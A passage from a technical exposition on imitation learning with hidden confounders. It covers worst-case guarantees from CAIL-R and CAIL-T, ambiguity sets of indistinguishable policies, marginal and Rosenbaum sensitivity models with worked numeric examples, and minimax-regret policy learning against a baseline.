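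The three-state example also depends on how much the mix of contexts may have changed. An analyst who knew that the mix was 70/30 both during the demonstrations and today could reject the swapped policy, because it would go to B in only 30% of episodes. This assumes that the expert always makes the same choice in the same context. If the mix is 70/30 today, the swapped policy fits the demonstrations only if the odds of context 1 have changed by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. For a mix of 55/45 the factor is about 1.5, and for 50/50 the swapped policy fits with no change. An analyst who knows roughly how the mix has changed may be able to rule out the catastrophic policy, unless the contexts are almost equally common.

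Neither theorem measures how many of the compatible environments are bad, or how likely they are. In the clinic, a clone that copies the physician's treatment frequencies would have a 32% recovery rate, two percentage points above the physician's, because the physician had been using age badly. The best adjusted imitators in the maze of Tagor and colleagues also outscored their expert. Both theorems allow such results and rule out only a guarantee made in advance from the record alone. Adding a known causal diagram or a valid instrument to the record can rule out the environments on which the proofs depend.

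Some weaker guarantees need no further assumptions. In a one-step task with k actions, an imitator that picks uniformly at random is certain to earn at least 1/k of the expert's reward, even if the record contains no rewards, because its worst-case value is the average of the k terms that add up to the expert's value. In the coin game this guarantees 0.4, half of what the expert earned. The guarantee becomes much weaker over many steps, since one bad transition can deprive the imitator of all later reward.

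Ruan and colleagues show that when the confounder affects only the rewards or only the transitions, the full guarantee returns for some records. It does not return for all of them, because the one-step proof uses only the rewards, and the coin game has no transitions to confound.

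## What an imitator can guarantee when only part of the problem is confounded

Sometimes an analyst knows that the confounder affects only the rewards or only the transitions. The imitator can then learn the unconfounded part from the record and needs worst-case bounds only for the other. Ruan and colleagues give one algorithm for each case. Neither needs recorded rewards or a limit on the confounder's strength, but the imitator is certain to match the expert only if a quantity called the gap is zero or less. Whether the gap can be that small depends mostly on which reward functions the analyst can rule out beforehand.

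### The gap and adversarial imitation

Both algorithms adapt generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert. The imitator's policy is trained in the environment or a simulator, and receives a higher training signal the closer the discriminator's estimate is to 1. If the discriminator ends up doing no better than chance, the imitator takes each action in each state as often as the expert did, which means the two have the same occupancy measure. Without confounding, they then earn the same total under any reward that depends on the state and action.

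Bareinboim and colleagues describe GAIL as one way to solve a game. The imitator picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the candidate reward function under which that policy falls furthest behind the expert. Let ρ(s) be the expert's discounted number of visits to state s, and ρ_π(s) the imitator's. The value of the game is the gap:

gap = min over π, max over R, of Σ R(s, x) · [ P(x | s) · ρ(s) − π(x | s) · ρ_π(s) ]

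If the gap is zero, the imitator does at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward, and if the gap is negative, it does better. Suppose the driver's distance from the car ahead equals the action X, the reward is α times that distance, and the driver chooses X = 1 in 90% of rounds. If the analyst knows that α is positive, the imitator can always choose 1, which gives a gap of −0.1α. If α could also be negative, the imitator has to match the driver's 90% exactly, and the gap is zero.

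This version of the gap is misleading when the record is confounded. In the coin game with an expert that never errs, both actions have a recorded average reward of 1, so the formula gives a gap of zero for every policy, even though every policy earns half of what the expert earns.

### When only the reward is confounded

If the transitions are unconfounded, the analyst can calculate how often any policy would visit each state. What remains unknown is the reward for setting an action, but the no-assumption bounds put it at P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) or more, where R̃ is the average reward in the record. Ruan and colleagues substitute this lower bound for the imitator's reward and leave the expert's reward as it is:

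gap = min over π, max over R̃, of Σ R̃(s, x) · P(x | s) · [ ρ(s) − π(x | s) · ρ_π(s) ]

They prove that if this gap is zero or less, the policy that solves the program performs at least as well as the expert in every environment that fits the record. If the gap is positive, the policy can fall short of the expert by at most that amount.

Their algorithm for this program, CAIL-R, changes GAIL in one respect. It repeats these steps:

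1. Run the current policy and collect the states and actions that it produces.
2. Train the discriminator on the expert's pairs and the imitator's pairs, multiplying the weight of each imitator pair by P(x | s), the probability that the expert takes that action in that state.
3. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning method, multiplying the discriminator's signal by the same P(x | s).

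An action keeps most of its training signal if the expert takes it 90% of the time, but only a tenth if the expert takes it 10% of the time. The imitator therefore takes the expert's usual action more often than the expert does. In a one-step task where the expert takes action 1 in 80% of rounds, GAIL's policy also takes it 80% of the time, while the exact solution to the CAIL-R game takes it about 94% of the time.

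This shift raises the reward the imitator can guarantee. If both actions have the same average reward in the record, the 80% policy guarantees 68% of the expert's reward, and the 94% policy guarantees about 76%. Always taking action 1 would guarantee 80%, the most any policy can guarantee here.

### Why a constant reward defeats the certificate

A short calculation, which Ruan and colleagues do not include, shows how demanding the condition on the gap is. Suppose that the candidate rewards include a positive constant c, meaning that the recorded reward averages c for every action in every state. Let A(s) be the probability that the expert and the imitator pick the same action in state s when they choose independently:

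A(s) = Σ π(x | s) · P(x | s), summed over the actions x

Both occupancy measures add up to the same total, 1 / (1 − discount factor). For the constant reward, the sum in the CAIL-R program therefore simplifies to

c · Σ ρ_π(s) · [ 1 − A(s) ]

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if A(s) = 1 in every state the imitator visits. That requires the expert to always take the same action in each of those states, and the imitator to copy it. If the expert's actions vary in any of them, the gap is positive and the certificate fails.

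An imitator can do worse than the expert even when every action has the same average recorded reward, because in the worst case an action yields nothing in the rounds where the expert chose a different one. In the coin game with q = 0.8, both actions have a recorded average of 0.8 and the imitator and the expert agree half the time, so the worst-case gap is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Ruan and colleagues derive the CAIL-R training procedure for the class of all real-valued reward functions, as in GAIL, with a penalty on complicated functions. This class contains every positive constant. Without the penalty, the program for this class can certify an imitator only if the expert is deterministic in the states that the imitator visits.

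The penalised training objective can't serve as the certificate either, although Ruan and colleagues use the same symbol for both quantities. The objective is an average of logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1, so it is never above zero, and treating a non-positive value as the certificate would certify every imitator, however bad.

### A case where the certificate holds

The certificate is achievable when the class of rewards is narrower. Ruan and colleagues publish the full distribution of one small test problem, which has two states, two actions and a confounded reward. In state 0, the expert earns an average of 0.5004 per step, of which 0.5002 comes from action 1. State 1 offers almost no reward, but action 0 leads back to state 0 in 68% of cases and action 1 in only 51%.

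The table shows what these probabilities imply with a discount factor of 0.9, assuming the analyst knows the recorded average rewards up to a positive scale factor. The last column gives the expert's actual total discounted reward and, for each other policy, the lowest total consistent with the recorded data.

| Policy | Discounted visits to state 0 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5.25 | 2.63 |
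| Behavioural clone | 5.25 | at least 1.63 |
| Always action 1 | 4.99 | at least 2.50 |
| Action 1 in state 0, action 0 in state 1 | 5.62 | at least 2.81 |

The policy in the last row is guaranteed to beat the expert by 0.18, even though the reward is confounded and the expert sees more than the imitator. It loses almost no reward in state 0, because nearly all the expert's reward there came from one action. It also returns to state 0 more often than the expert does, which is guaranteed because the transitions are unconfounded. "Always action 1" does not return to state 0 more often than the expert, and it is not guaranteed to beat the expert.

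With the same record and the same confounder, the gap is at least 4.0 out of a maximum total of 10 if the analyst can't exclude a constant reward of 1. The guarantee comes from knowing that the reward is concentrated on one action in one state, and demonstrations don't provide that information.

The condition is even stricter in a one-step task, because the imitator has no better states to reach. It allows at most one action in each state to have a positive recorded reward, as in the clinic, where all the physician's successes came from treatment 1.

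### When only the transitions are confounded

In the second case, the recorded average reward R̃(s, x) is also what the imitator gets when it sets the action, but the imitator does not know where its actions will lead. The bounds on transitions leave a whole set of possible transition probabilities T, and each one implies a different occupancy measure ρ_π(s; T). Ruan and colleagues let the opponent choose T as well as the reward:

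gap = min over π, max over R, max over T, of Σ R(s, x) · [ P(x | s) · ρ(s) − π(x | s) · ρ_π(s; T) ]

Their second algorithm, CAIL-T, trains the policy on the worst occupancy measure that the record allows. It builds this measure by giving the worst next state as much probability as the bounds allow, as in the earlier worst-case calculations. The imitator then practises under these transitions, and the discriminator compares the resulting states and actions with the expert's. Since the worst state can change as the policy improves, the algorithm has to search for it repeatedly, using what Ruan and colleagues call a heuristic.

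For example, suppose the expert takes action x in half of the cases. Of those cases, 90% lead to a state worth 0.8 and the rest to a state worth 0.2. In the recorded data, the next state after x is therefore worth 0.74 on average. In the worst case, only 45% of cases reach the better state, and the average falls to 0.47.

In this program, a constant reward adds nothing to the gap, because every policy collects it at every step wherever the transitions lead. But if every combination of state, action and next state occurs in the record, the gap is positive whenever the candidates include a reward that depends only on the state and differs between states. With such a reward, the imitator can't gain anything immediately by choosing a different action. And whenever the expert would have acted differently, the worst-case transitions send the imitator to the worst state, while the expert went to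 one at least as good.

Many natural rewards have this form. A reward for a patient's survival, for example, depends on the patient's state and not directly on which drugs the physician gave. The certificate is easier to obtain when the reward depends directly on the actions, as in the driving example with a positive α. An imitator that always picks the action with the higher reward is then ahead of the expert at every step, whatever the transitions are.

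### What the experiments measured

Ruan and colleagues test CAIL-R on a simulated driving task. The state includes the speeds of two cars and the distance between them, and the action is to accelerate or brake. Only the expert can see the confounder, such as a slippery road, which affects a reward that combines safety, comfort and efficiency. No adjustment set exists. Over 100 trajectories, CAIL-R earned more than both behavioural cloning and GAIL, although all three used the same information. This comparison does not establish that CAIL-R matched the expert.

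The CAIL-T experiment uses MIMIC-III, a database of real intensive-care records. The state describes the patient's condition, for example a prolonged high heart rate, and the action is whether to give a drug. The reward represents the doctor's aims, such as avoiding death. Variables missing from the database, such as the patient's socioeconomic status or the caregiver's experience, may affect both the treatment and the patient's next state. CAIL-T had the highest return of the methods tested, and neither cloning nor standard inverse reinforcement learning matched the expert.

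These returns come from simulation, so the ranking depends on how the simulation models the missing variables.

Ruan and colleagues do not report the solved gap in either experiment, only returns. Returns measure how a policy did in one environment, whereas the certificate covers every environment that fits the record. The results are good evidence that worst-case training can help in practice, but they do not show that the guarantee applied in either task. For the two-state problem in the table above, they report that CAIL-R did best and that cloning and GAIL fell short of the expert, which agrees with the calculated bounds.

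Adversarial training may also struggle on longer tasks. Tagor and colleagues say that an earlier causal version of GAIL, which relies on adjustment sets, was designed for short tasks with few variables. Two newer inverse reinforcement learning methods did substantially better on long tasks with the same kind of adjustment.

### Policies that the record cannot tell apart

An imitator that can see the confounder while it acts is in a stronger position. In the setting of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the context is missing only from the demonstrations, so the imitator learns the transitions by practising and needs no worst-case bounds for them, though it still never sees a reward. Their theorem about catastrophic policies relied on a change in the mix of contexts, so we now assume that the mix stays the same.

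The imitator can then list every deterministic policy whose occupancy measure, averaged over the contexts, equals the one in the record. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this list the ambiguity set. They prove that the imitator can't use the record to rule out any policy in the set. If the reward is 1 for doing what a given policy in the set does in each state and context, and 0 for anything else, then that policy is the only optimal one, and an expert following it would have left the same record.

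The size of the set depends on the mix of contexts. In the three-state example, a 70/30 mix leaves only the expert's policy in the set, so the imitator can recover it exactly. With a 50/50 mix, the set also contains the swapped policy, which earns no reward.

When several policies remain, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest picking one at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. They call the result the mean policy, and its value is the average over the set. If a share α of the set is optimal, then

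value of the mean policy ≥ α · optimal value + (1 − α) · lowest value in the set

In the 50/50 example, α is one half and the lowest value is zero, so the mean policy earns half of what the expert earns. Sticking to one policy for the whole episode matters because an imitator that chose afresh at every step might walk into an obstacle that one policy passes on the left and another on the right.

The imitator doesn't know α, because it doesn't know which policies are optimal. But if the expert is optimal and deterministic, at least one policy in the set is optimal. If rewards are also never negative, a set of n policies guarantees at least 1/n of the expert's value.

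That guarantee can be very weak. Suppose a one-step task has three equally common contexts and three actions, with a different action rewarded in each context. Each action appears a third of the time in the record, and six policies fit it, one for each way of pairing actions with contexts. The formula guarantees 1/6 of the expert's value, but the actual average over the six policies is 1/3, the same as an imitator would get by choosing actions at random without any record. The record is more useful when it excludes most policies, as with the 70/30 mix.

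Finding the set can also take a long time. The algorithm of Tennenholtz and colleagues repeatedly looks for a policy that matches the record but differs as much as possible from those already found, and it stops when it finds a policy again. They prove that, with a suitable setting and exact optimisation, it finds the whole set in as many rounds as there are policies in the set. With ten equally common contexts and ten actions, it would need 3,628,800 rounds.

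### Rewards that depend little on the context

The ambiguity is harmless if the context does not affect the reward. A policy's value is then the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the share of time the policy spends there. Every policy in the ambiguity set has the same shares as the expert, so the imitator can pick any of them and match the expert's value.

Tennenholtz and colleagues test this in a 15-by-15 grid with four rooms, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting a mine. The expert saw the layout of the walls, but the demonstrations omitted it. The imitator could see the layout when it acted. The walls affect how the agent can move but not its reward. The imitator did about equally well whether or not the layouts had the same distribution as in the demonstrations.

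Their theorem also covers such changes, provided that every context the imitator meets occurs in the demonstrations. But the theorem as stated is too strong. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Action a reaches it in contexts 1 and 2, and no action reaches it in context 3. The expert takes action a in the first two contexts and action b in the third. The three contexts make up 25%, 25% and 50% of the demonstration episodes, so the expert takes action a, and reaches the goal, in half of them.

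If the mix changes to 50%, 25% and 25%, a policy that takes action a only in context 1 also takes it half the time and reaches the goal half the time. This policy matches the record exactly, but an imitator that also took action a in context 2 would succeed in 75% of episodes. The error in the proof is to treat the imitator's value under the new mix as a value under the old one. It shows only that the imitator does as well as the expert did in the demonstrations. After a large shift, there may be no policy that matches the record. If context 3 made up 75% of episodes, no policy could reach the goal half the time.

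With an unchanged mix, the guarantee weakens gradually as the reward starts to depend on the context. Suppose that some reward function that ignores the context is always within ε of the true reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that any policy in the ambiguity set then loses at most 2ε compared with the expert, with values on the scale of an average reward per step. The expert and the imitator have the same value under the reward function that ignores the context. The difference between that function and the true reward can raise the expert's value by at most ε and lower the imitator's by at most ε.

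For a robot that feeds patients, most of the reward might come from getting the spoon to the mouth, and a small part from using the pressure each patient likes. If these preferences change the reward by at most 0.05 in either direction, the imitator loses at most 0.1. The analyst has to justify the 0.05 with information from outside the demonstrations, which contain no rewards. In a one-step version of the B and C example, the reward for each choice is 1 in one context and 0 in the other, so ε is 0.5 and the bound allows a loss of 1, which is what the swapped policy loses.

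## Sensitivity models: limiting how strong the confounder can be

An analyst can narrow the no-assumption bounds by assuming a limit on how much hidden information could have shifted the expert's choices. Statisticians call this kind of assumption a sensitivity model.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Tan introduced the marginal sensitivity model in 2006, and most work on confounded policies builds on it. The model compares the nominal propensity P(x | s), which the data determine, with the true propensity P(x | s, u), which they do not. The true propensity is the probability that the expert takes action x in state s when the hidden variable has the value u. The model assumes that the odds of the two differ by at most a factor Γ (gamma), for every state, action and value of the confounder:

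1/Γ ≤ [ P(x | s, u) / (1 − P(x | s, u)) ] / [ P(x | s) / (1 − P(x | s)) ] ≤ Γ

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4. With Γ = 1, the two propensities are equal and there is no unobserved confounding. Suppose a driver brakes in half of all cases at a given speed and distance. If Γ = 2, nothing else the driver saw could have raised the probability of braking above 2/3 or lowered it below 1/3.

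The model makes no assumption about how the propensity depends on U or how many hidden variables U contains, as Dorn and Guo (2021) note in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*. It also sets no limit on how strongly U affects the reward.

The limit on propensities becomes a bound on value through inverse propensity weighting. If the expert takes action x in a quarter of the rounds with a certain value of U, each recorded round of that kind has to stand for four. An analyst who knew the true propensities could therefore multiply each reward that followed x by 1 / P(x | s, u), count zero for all other rounds, and average. The result would be the value of always choosing x. The true weights are unknown, but Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, solve the inequality above for their range:

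1 + (1/Γ) · (1/P(x | s) − 1) ≤ weight ≤ 1 + Γ · (1/P(x | s) − 1)

The worst case is the choice of weights in this range that gives the lowest value.

### The coin example under different limits

With q = 0.8, the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.8 when U = 0 and 0.2 when U = 1, and its nominal propensity is 0.5. The true odds of action 1 are 4 and 1/4, and the nominal odds are 1, so the smallest Γ consistent with this expert is 4. With Γ = 4, the weights lie between 1.25 and 5.

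Action 1 earned a reward in 40% of all recorded rounds and no reward in another 10%. Let w₁ be the average weight on the rewarded rounds and w₀ the average weight on the unrewarded ones. The value of always choosing action 1 is then 0.4 · w₁. The two weights also depend on each other, because together the weighted rounds have to represent every round exactly once:

0.4 · w₁ + 0.1 · w₀ = 1

For the lower bound, w₁ takes its minimum of 1.25, which makes w₀ equal to 5 and the value 0.5. For the upper bound, w₀ takes its minimum of 1.25, which leaves 0.875 for the rewarded rounds. The same calculation for other limits gives:

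| Γ | Range of weights | Value of always choosing action 1 | Contains the true value, 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | No |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.7 to 0.85 | No |
| 4 | 1.25 to 5 | 0.5 to 0.875 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.1 to 11 | 0.44 to 0.89 | Yes |
| No limit | 1 or more | 0.4 to 0.9 | Yes |

An analyst who picks Γ = 2 gets a narrow interval that excludes the truth, and can't detect the mistake from the data because a model with no confounder fits them perfectly. Choosing Γ therefore requires outside knowledge, and a later section discusses where to find it. With the correct value, Γ = 4, the imitator earns exactly the guaranteed 0.5, because the original coin game is the worst environment that this value allows.

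A limit on the confounder can also show that one action is better than another, which the no-assumption bounds never can. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, the expert takes each of two actions half the time, and the recorded rewards average 0.8 after action 1 and 0.3 after action 0. With Γ = 2, action 1 is worth at least 0.7 and action 0 at most 0.45, so action 1 is better. The two intervals don't meet until Γ reaches 3.5.

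### Why the averaging constraint makes the bound sharp

If the analyst ignored the averaging constraint in the coin example, the lower bound for Γ = 2 would be 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, but no environment within the limit has this value. The value 0.7 is possible. Suppose action 1 would pay in 70% of rounds, and the expert takes it in 4/7 of those rounds and 1/3 of the others. This reproduces the recorded shares of 0.4 and 0.1, and the true odds are 4/3 and 1/2, both within a factor of 2 of the nominal odds.

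Dorn and Guo prove that such an environment always exists. Any weights that stay within the range and average correctly in every observed state correspond to some environment that fits the record and respects Γ. The bound is therefore sharp, meaning that the data and the model cannot exclude any more values.

The weights have to average correctly in each state separately, not just overall. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mild cases and half severe, and its physicians treat half of each group. All the treated mild patients recover and none of the treated severe ones do. With Γ = 2, an analyst who checks only the overall average could give the mild cases a weight of 1.5 and the severe cases 2.5, and conclude that treating everyone might cure as few as 37.5% of patients. But these weights imply that the physicians treated 67% of mild patients and 40% of severe ones, when they actually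 treated 50% of each. With the constraint applied to each group, the recovery rate is exactly 50% for any finite Γ.

The sharp interval can be much narrower than the one given by an earlier method, which Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya published in 2019. In an example from Dorn and Guo, the expert chooses between two actions by a coin flip, and the reward equals the observed state plus standard normal noise. The sharp interval for Γ = 2 runs from −0.27 to 0.27, whatever the state's variance. The earlier method's interval is at least twice as wide when that variance is 3, and at least ten times as wide when it is 99.

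When the state is continuous, requiring the right average in every state means infinitely many constraints. Dorn and Guo show that the solution is nevertheless simple. In each state, the worst case gives the highest allowed weight to the lowest rewards recorded after x, up to a share 1/(Γ + 1) of them, and the lowest allowed weight to the rest. Let L be the average of that lowest share and H the average of the others. Rearranging their solution gives the worst value of setting x in state s:

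P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) + (1 − P(x | s)) · [ Γ/(Γ + 1) · L + 1/(Γ + 1) · H ]

The first term is the same as in the no-assumption bound, and the bracket replaces the zero that bound used for the missing rewards. In the coin example with Γ = 4, the lowest fifth of the rewards are all 0 and the rest are all 1. The bracket is then 0.2, and the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Kallus and Zhou instead divide the weighted rewards by the total weight. In the coin example with Γ = 2, this widens the interval from [0.7, 0.85] to [0.667, 0.889]. Reaching 0.667 requires a weight of 3.33 on the unrewarded rounds after the division, which exceeds the limit of 3. In this example, the interval is sharp only for a looser model, in which an adversary may also rescale all of an action's weights together. Kallus and Zhou describe their interval as sharp, but Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and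 Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, class it as not sharp under the marginal sensitivity model, and the coin example supports them.

Dorn and Guo's proof covers two actions. In *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2024), Ishikawa, He and Kanamori left open whether the same constraint is enough for general policies and more than two actions. Hess and colleagues have since given a sharp formula for any finite number of actions. The bound for a policy is the average of the bounds for the individual actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one.

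With limited data, the analyst also has to estimate the cutoff for the lowest share of rewards. An error in that estimate makes Dorn and Guo's interval too wide rather than too narrow, at least with enough data and continuous rewards. In small samples, the sharper method's intervals can still cover the full range of possible values less often than intended. In one simulation with 500 observations, they did so 85.4% of the time instead of the intended 90%, while the older method's intervals always did.

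### Experts who act on hidden information without exception

As Γ grows, the bracketed term in the formula falls towards the lowest reward recorded after action x, which may be higher than the lowest possible reward. The method therefore fails completely for some experts.

In the coin game with an expert that never errs, the true propensity of action 1 is either 1 or 0. Its odds are therefore infinite or zero, so no finite Γ admits this expert. An analyst may not notice, because every recorded reward is 1. L and H are then both 1, and the formula gives either action a value of exactly 1 for any finite Γ, although the true value is 0.5.

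The table shows how the problem grows as the expert improves. The true value of always choosing action 1 is 0.5 in every row.

| Expert's accuracy q | Smallest Γ that admits the expert | Interval with that Γ | Interval with Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.667 | 0.45 to 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 to 0.875 | 0.7 to 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.5 to 0.995 | 0.985 to 0.993 |
| 1 | None | None | 1 |

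With a fixed Γ, a better expert makes the interval both narrower and more wrong.

In the clinic example, this leads to the wrong decision. None of the recorded patients on treatment 0 recovered, so for every finite Γ the method gives a recovery rate of exactly zero under treatment 0 and at least 30% under treatment 1. An imitator would choose treatment 1 with apparent certainty, although treatment 0 is better. Unlike these bounds, the no-assumption bounds include the true recovery rates.

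Weighting can only reuse recorded outcomes. If the expert never takes an action when U has a certain value, the data contain no outcome for that action at that value, and no choice of weights can supply one. Kallus and Zhou exclude such cases by assuming that the true propensity of every action stays above some positive number. This assumption is reasonable in many applications, but less so in imitation learning, where the expert is recorded because it is good at the task, since an expert with decisive private information has little reason to act at random.

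The model fails if even one value of U makes the expert's action certain when the observed state alone does not. For example, if a driver always brakes on seeing brake lights ahead, no finite Γ holds, even if the driver brakes unpredictably the rest of the time. The model does not fail if the observed state alone determines the action, as with a driver who always brakes below five metres, because the weight is then 1 whatever U is.

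The marginal sensitivity model therefore suits experts whose hidden information influences but does not fully determine their decisions. It can also suit data pooled from many experts. If each physician reacts to an unrecorded symptom in a fixed way, but 70% of them treat it and 30% do not, the pooled propensity is 0.7 and the odds are finite. This works only if the choice of physician is unrelated to how well the patient would respond.

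### Other ways to limit the confounder

Rosenbaum's sensitivity model, developed for studies of matched pairs, limits the odds ratio of an action between two cases with the same observed state but different values of U. In the coin example with q = 0.8, the odds of action 1 are 4 when U = 0 and 1/4 when U = 1, so the Rosenbaum ratio is 16, while the marginal model needs Γ = 4 for the same expert.

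Kallus and Zhou call the two models generally incomparable at equal values of Γ. When both refer to the same U, though, a marginal limit of Γ implies a Rosenbaum limit of Γ², because one case's true odds can be a factor Γ above the nominal odds and another's a factor Γ below. A Rosenbaum limit of Γ implies a marginal limit of the same size, because the nominal propensity is an average of the true ones and so lies between them. Entering 16 into the marginal model gives a valid but wider interval, from 0.425 to 0.894, while entering 4 into Rosenbaum's model excludes the true expert.

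The marginal model is also easier to work with. Dorn and Guo show that its worst case for one action and its best case for another can occur in the same environment, so subtracting the two bounds gives a sharp bound on the difference. Researchers using Rosenbaum's model have needed an extra symmetry assumption to get the same result.

Both models limit the most extreme value of U, however rare it is. Ishikawa and colleagues instead limit the average difference between the nominal and true propensities, using an f-divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one example, is 0.22 for the coin expert with q = 0.8. If instead U has no influence in 95% of rounds and pushes the probability of action 1 to 0.99 or 0.01 in the other 5%, the marginal model needs Γ = 99, but the average divergence is only 0.08. An average limit is therefore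 the better choice when the analyst believes that strong confounding is possible but rare.

Kallus and Zhou combine the two ideas by keeping the range of weights that Γ allows and adding a budget for how far the weights may differ from the nominal ones on average. They suggest setting this budget to a fraction of the largest deviation that Γ allows. In the coin example with Γ = 4, that fraction must be at least 0.4 to admit the true expert. With 0.2 and correctly averaged weights, the lower bound rises to 0.65, which is again too high.

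None of these average limits helps when the expert never takes some action at some value of U, because they still reweight the recorded rewards. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (Jun and Zincenko, 2026) has the same restriction. It limits the number of hidden types of people, because Jun and Zincenko find odds ratios hard to interpret. Their main model assumes that outcomes are normally distributed within each type and that every type sometimes receives each of the two treatments. The data then narrow down the possible number of types, which is two, three or four in a well-known dataset on job training. With two types, the average effect of training is either 0.28 or 0.56, compared with 0.07 in a standard regression. With three or more, the result is again a version of Manski's bounds.

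If the expert is deterministic, the analyst has to put the limit on the outcomes instead of the choices. Ishikawa and colleagues describe a model by Jin and others that limits how much an action's rewards could differ between the cases where the expert took it and the cases where the expert did not. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that the average rewards in the two sets of cases differ by at most d. In the coin example with q = 0.8, action 1 earns a reward of 1 in 80% of the rounds where the expert chose it and would have earned it in 20% of the others, so d has to be at least 0.6. If the expert never errs, the averages are 1 and 0, so d has to be 1, which gives the no-assumption bounds again.

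In less extreme problems, a limit of this kind can be informative. Suppose a driver brakes half the time at a certain speed and distance, earning 0.9 on average when braking, and braking in the other cases would have earned at most 0.2 less. Always braking is then worth at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, even if the driver always reacts to brake lights. The analyst needs to know something about how much unnecessary braking lowers the reward, but doesn't need to know what the driver saw.

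Another approach, which Jun and Zincenko attribute to Bonvini and Kennedy, limits the share of cases that are confounded at all. It can allow for an expert that acts on hidden information with certainty, if the expert does so only occasionally.

### Limiting how much the mix of contexts has changed

All the bounds so far need recorded rewards. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose a sensitivity model for demonstrations alone, in their setting where only the record omits the context and the mix of contexts may have changed. They use the same kind of odds ratio, but apply it to how common each context is. If ρ_e(c) is the share of demonstrations with context c and ρ_o(c) is its share today, they assume that

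1/Γ ≤ [ ρ_o(c) / (1 − ρ_o(c)) ] / [ ρ_e(c) / (1 − ρ_e(c)) ] ≤ Γ

This does not restrict the expert's propensities, so the expert can be deterministic. Here Γ = 1 means that the mix is unchanged, though there may still be confounding.

The imitator can no longer require policies to match the record exactly, because the expert's own policy would produce somewhat different frequencies under today's mix. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore widen the ambiguity set to include every deterministic policy whose occupancy measure is within a tolerance δ of the record for each state and action. They prove that δ = Γ − 1 is enough to keep the expert's policy in the set.

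This tolerance becomes useless once Γ exceeds 2. The occupancy measure is scaled to sum to 1, so a policy's entries can never differ from the recorded ones by more than 1, and any Γ above 2 lets every deterministic policy into the set. At Γ = 2, the demonstrations exclude a policy only if some entry differs from the record by exactly 1, as when the expert always takes one action in a one-state task and the policy always takes another.

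The theorem is much looser than it needs to be. In the three-state example, suppose contexts 1 and 2 occur in a 70/30 mix today, and 70% of the demonstrations went to B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recorded entries are 0.63 for B and 0.27 for C, while the swapped policy would now produce 0.27 and 0.63. The entries differ by 0.36, so the widened set includes the swapped policy once Γ exceeds 1.36.

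A test based on ratios does better. If the odds of each context have changed by at most a factor Γ, then its share and every entry of the expert's occupancy measure have also changed by at most Γ. The swapped policy's entries differ from the record by a factor of 2.33, so the imitator can reject it for any Γ below that. A stricter test is to check whether some earlier mix within the limit would have let the policy produce the record exactly. The swapped policy passes this test only if Γ is at least 5.4, the change in the odds calculated earlier. A limit of Γ = 3 therefore rules it out, although the theorem's own tolerance would admit every policy.

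Demonstrations are also more useful when the recorded behaviour reveals the context. Suppose two contexts are equally common today, and the imitator finds that a certain trajectory has a 90% probability of having come from context 1. If Γ = 2, Bayes' rule implies that this probability was at least 82% when the demonstrations were recorded. The imitator could then label most such demonstrations with the correct context and copy the expert separately in each context. Tennenholtz and colleagues give a general condition for this, which the imitator can check by practising in the environment, but they leave the method to future work.

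## Learning a policy against the worst allowed confounder

Once an analyst has set a limit Γ on the confounder, every policy has a range of possible values, and the imitator still has to choose a policy. For tasks with a single decision, Kallus and Zhou give a method that uses logged data to learn the policy directly. They published it as a conference paper in 2018 and as a journal article in 2021.

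### Improving on a baseline

The method compares each candidate policy π with a baseline π₀, which is whatever people would do otherwise. In medicine this is usually the current standard of care, which may be to treat nobody. A candidate's guaranteed improvement is its improvement under the least favourable weights that Γ allows:

guaranteed improvement = min over weights of Σ over actions x of the weighted average, in rounds with action x, of [π(x | s) − π₀(x | s)] · Y

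The imitator learns the policy that maximizes this number. Kallus and Zhou call the criterion minimax regret because it minimizes the largest possible shortfall against the baseline.

The quantity inside the average is a score for each recorded round. If the candidate treats everyone and the baseline treats no one, a treated patient's score is the reward, and an untreated patient's score is minus the reward. Where the two policies agree, the score is zero.

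With confounding, two analysts who use different baselines can learn different policies from the same record, because the least favourable weights depend on which two policies each analyst compares. The baseline would not matter without confounding, since subtracting the same number from every policy's value leaves their order unchanged.

The baseline can use only the observed state, so a policy that does as well as the baseline may still do worse than the expert. For example, a clone of the expert could serve as the baseline, but in the coin game with q = 0.8 the clone earns 0.5 while the expert earns 0.8. An analyst can check a policy against the expert by comparing the policy's lowest possible value with the expert's average reward in the logged data. In the earlier example with recorded averages of 0.8 after action 1 and 0.3 after action 0, the expert used each action half the time and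 so earned 0.55. If the limit Γ = 2 is correct, always choosing action 1 is worth at least 0.7, which is more than the expert earned.

### Finding the worst weights and updating the policy

The weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each average, which makes the inner problem a linear-fractional program. Raising a score's weight moves the average toward that score, so in the worst case every score below the average has its highest allowed weight and every score above it has its lowest. After sorting the scores, the algorithm only has to find the cutoff between the two groups.

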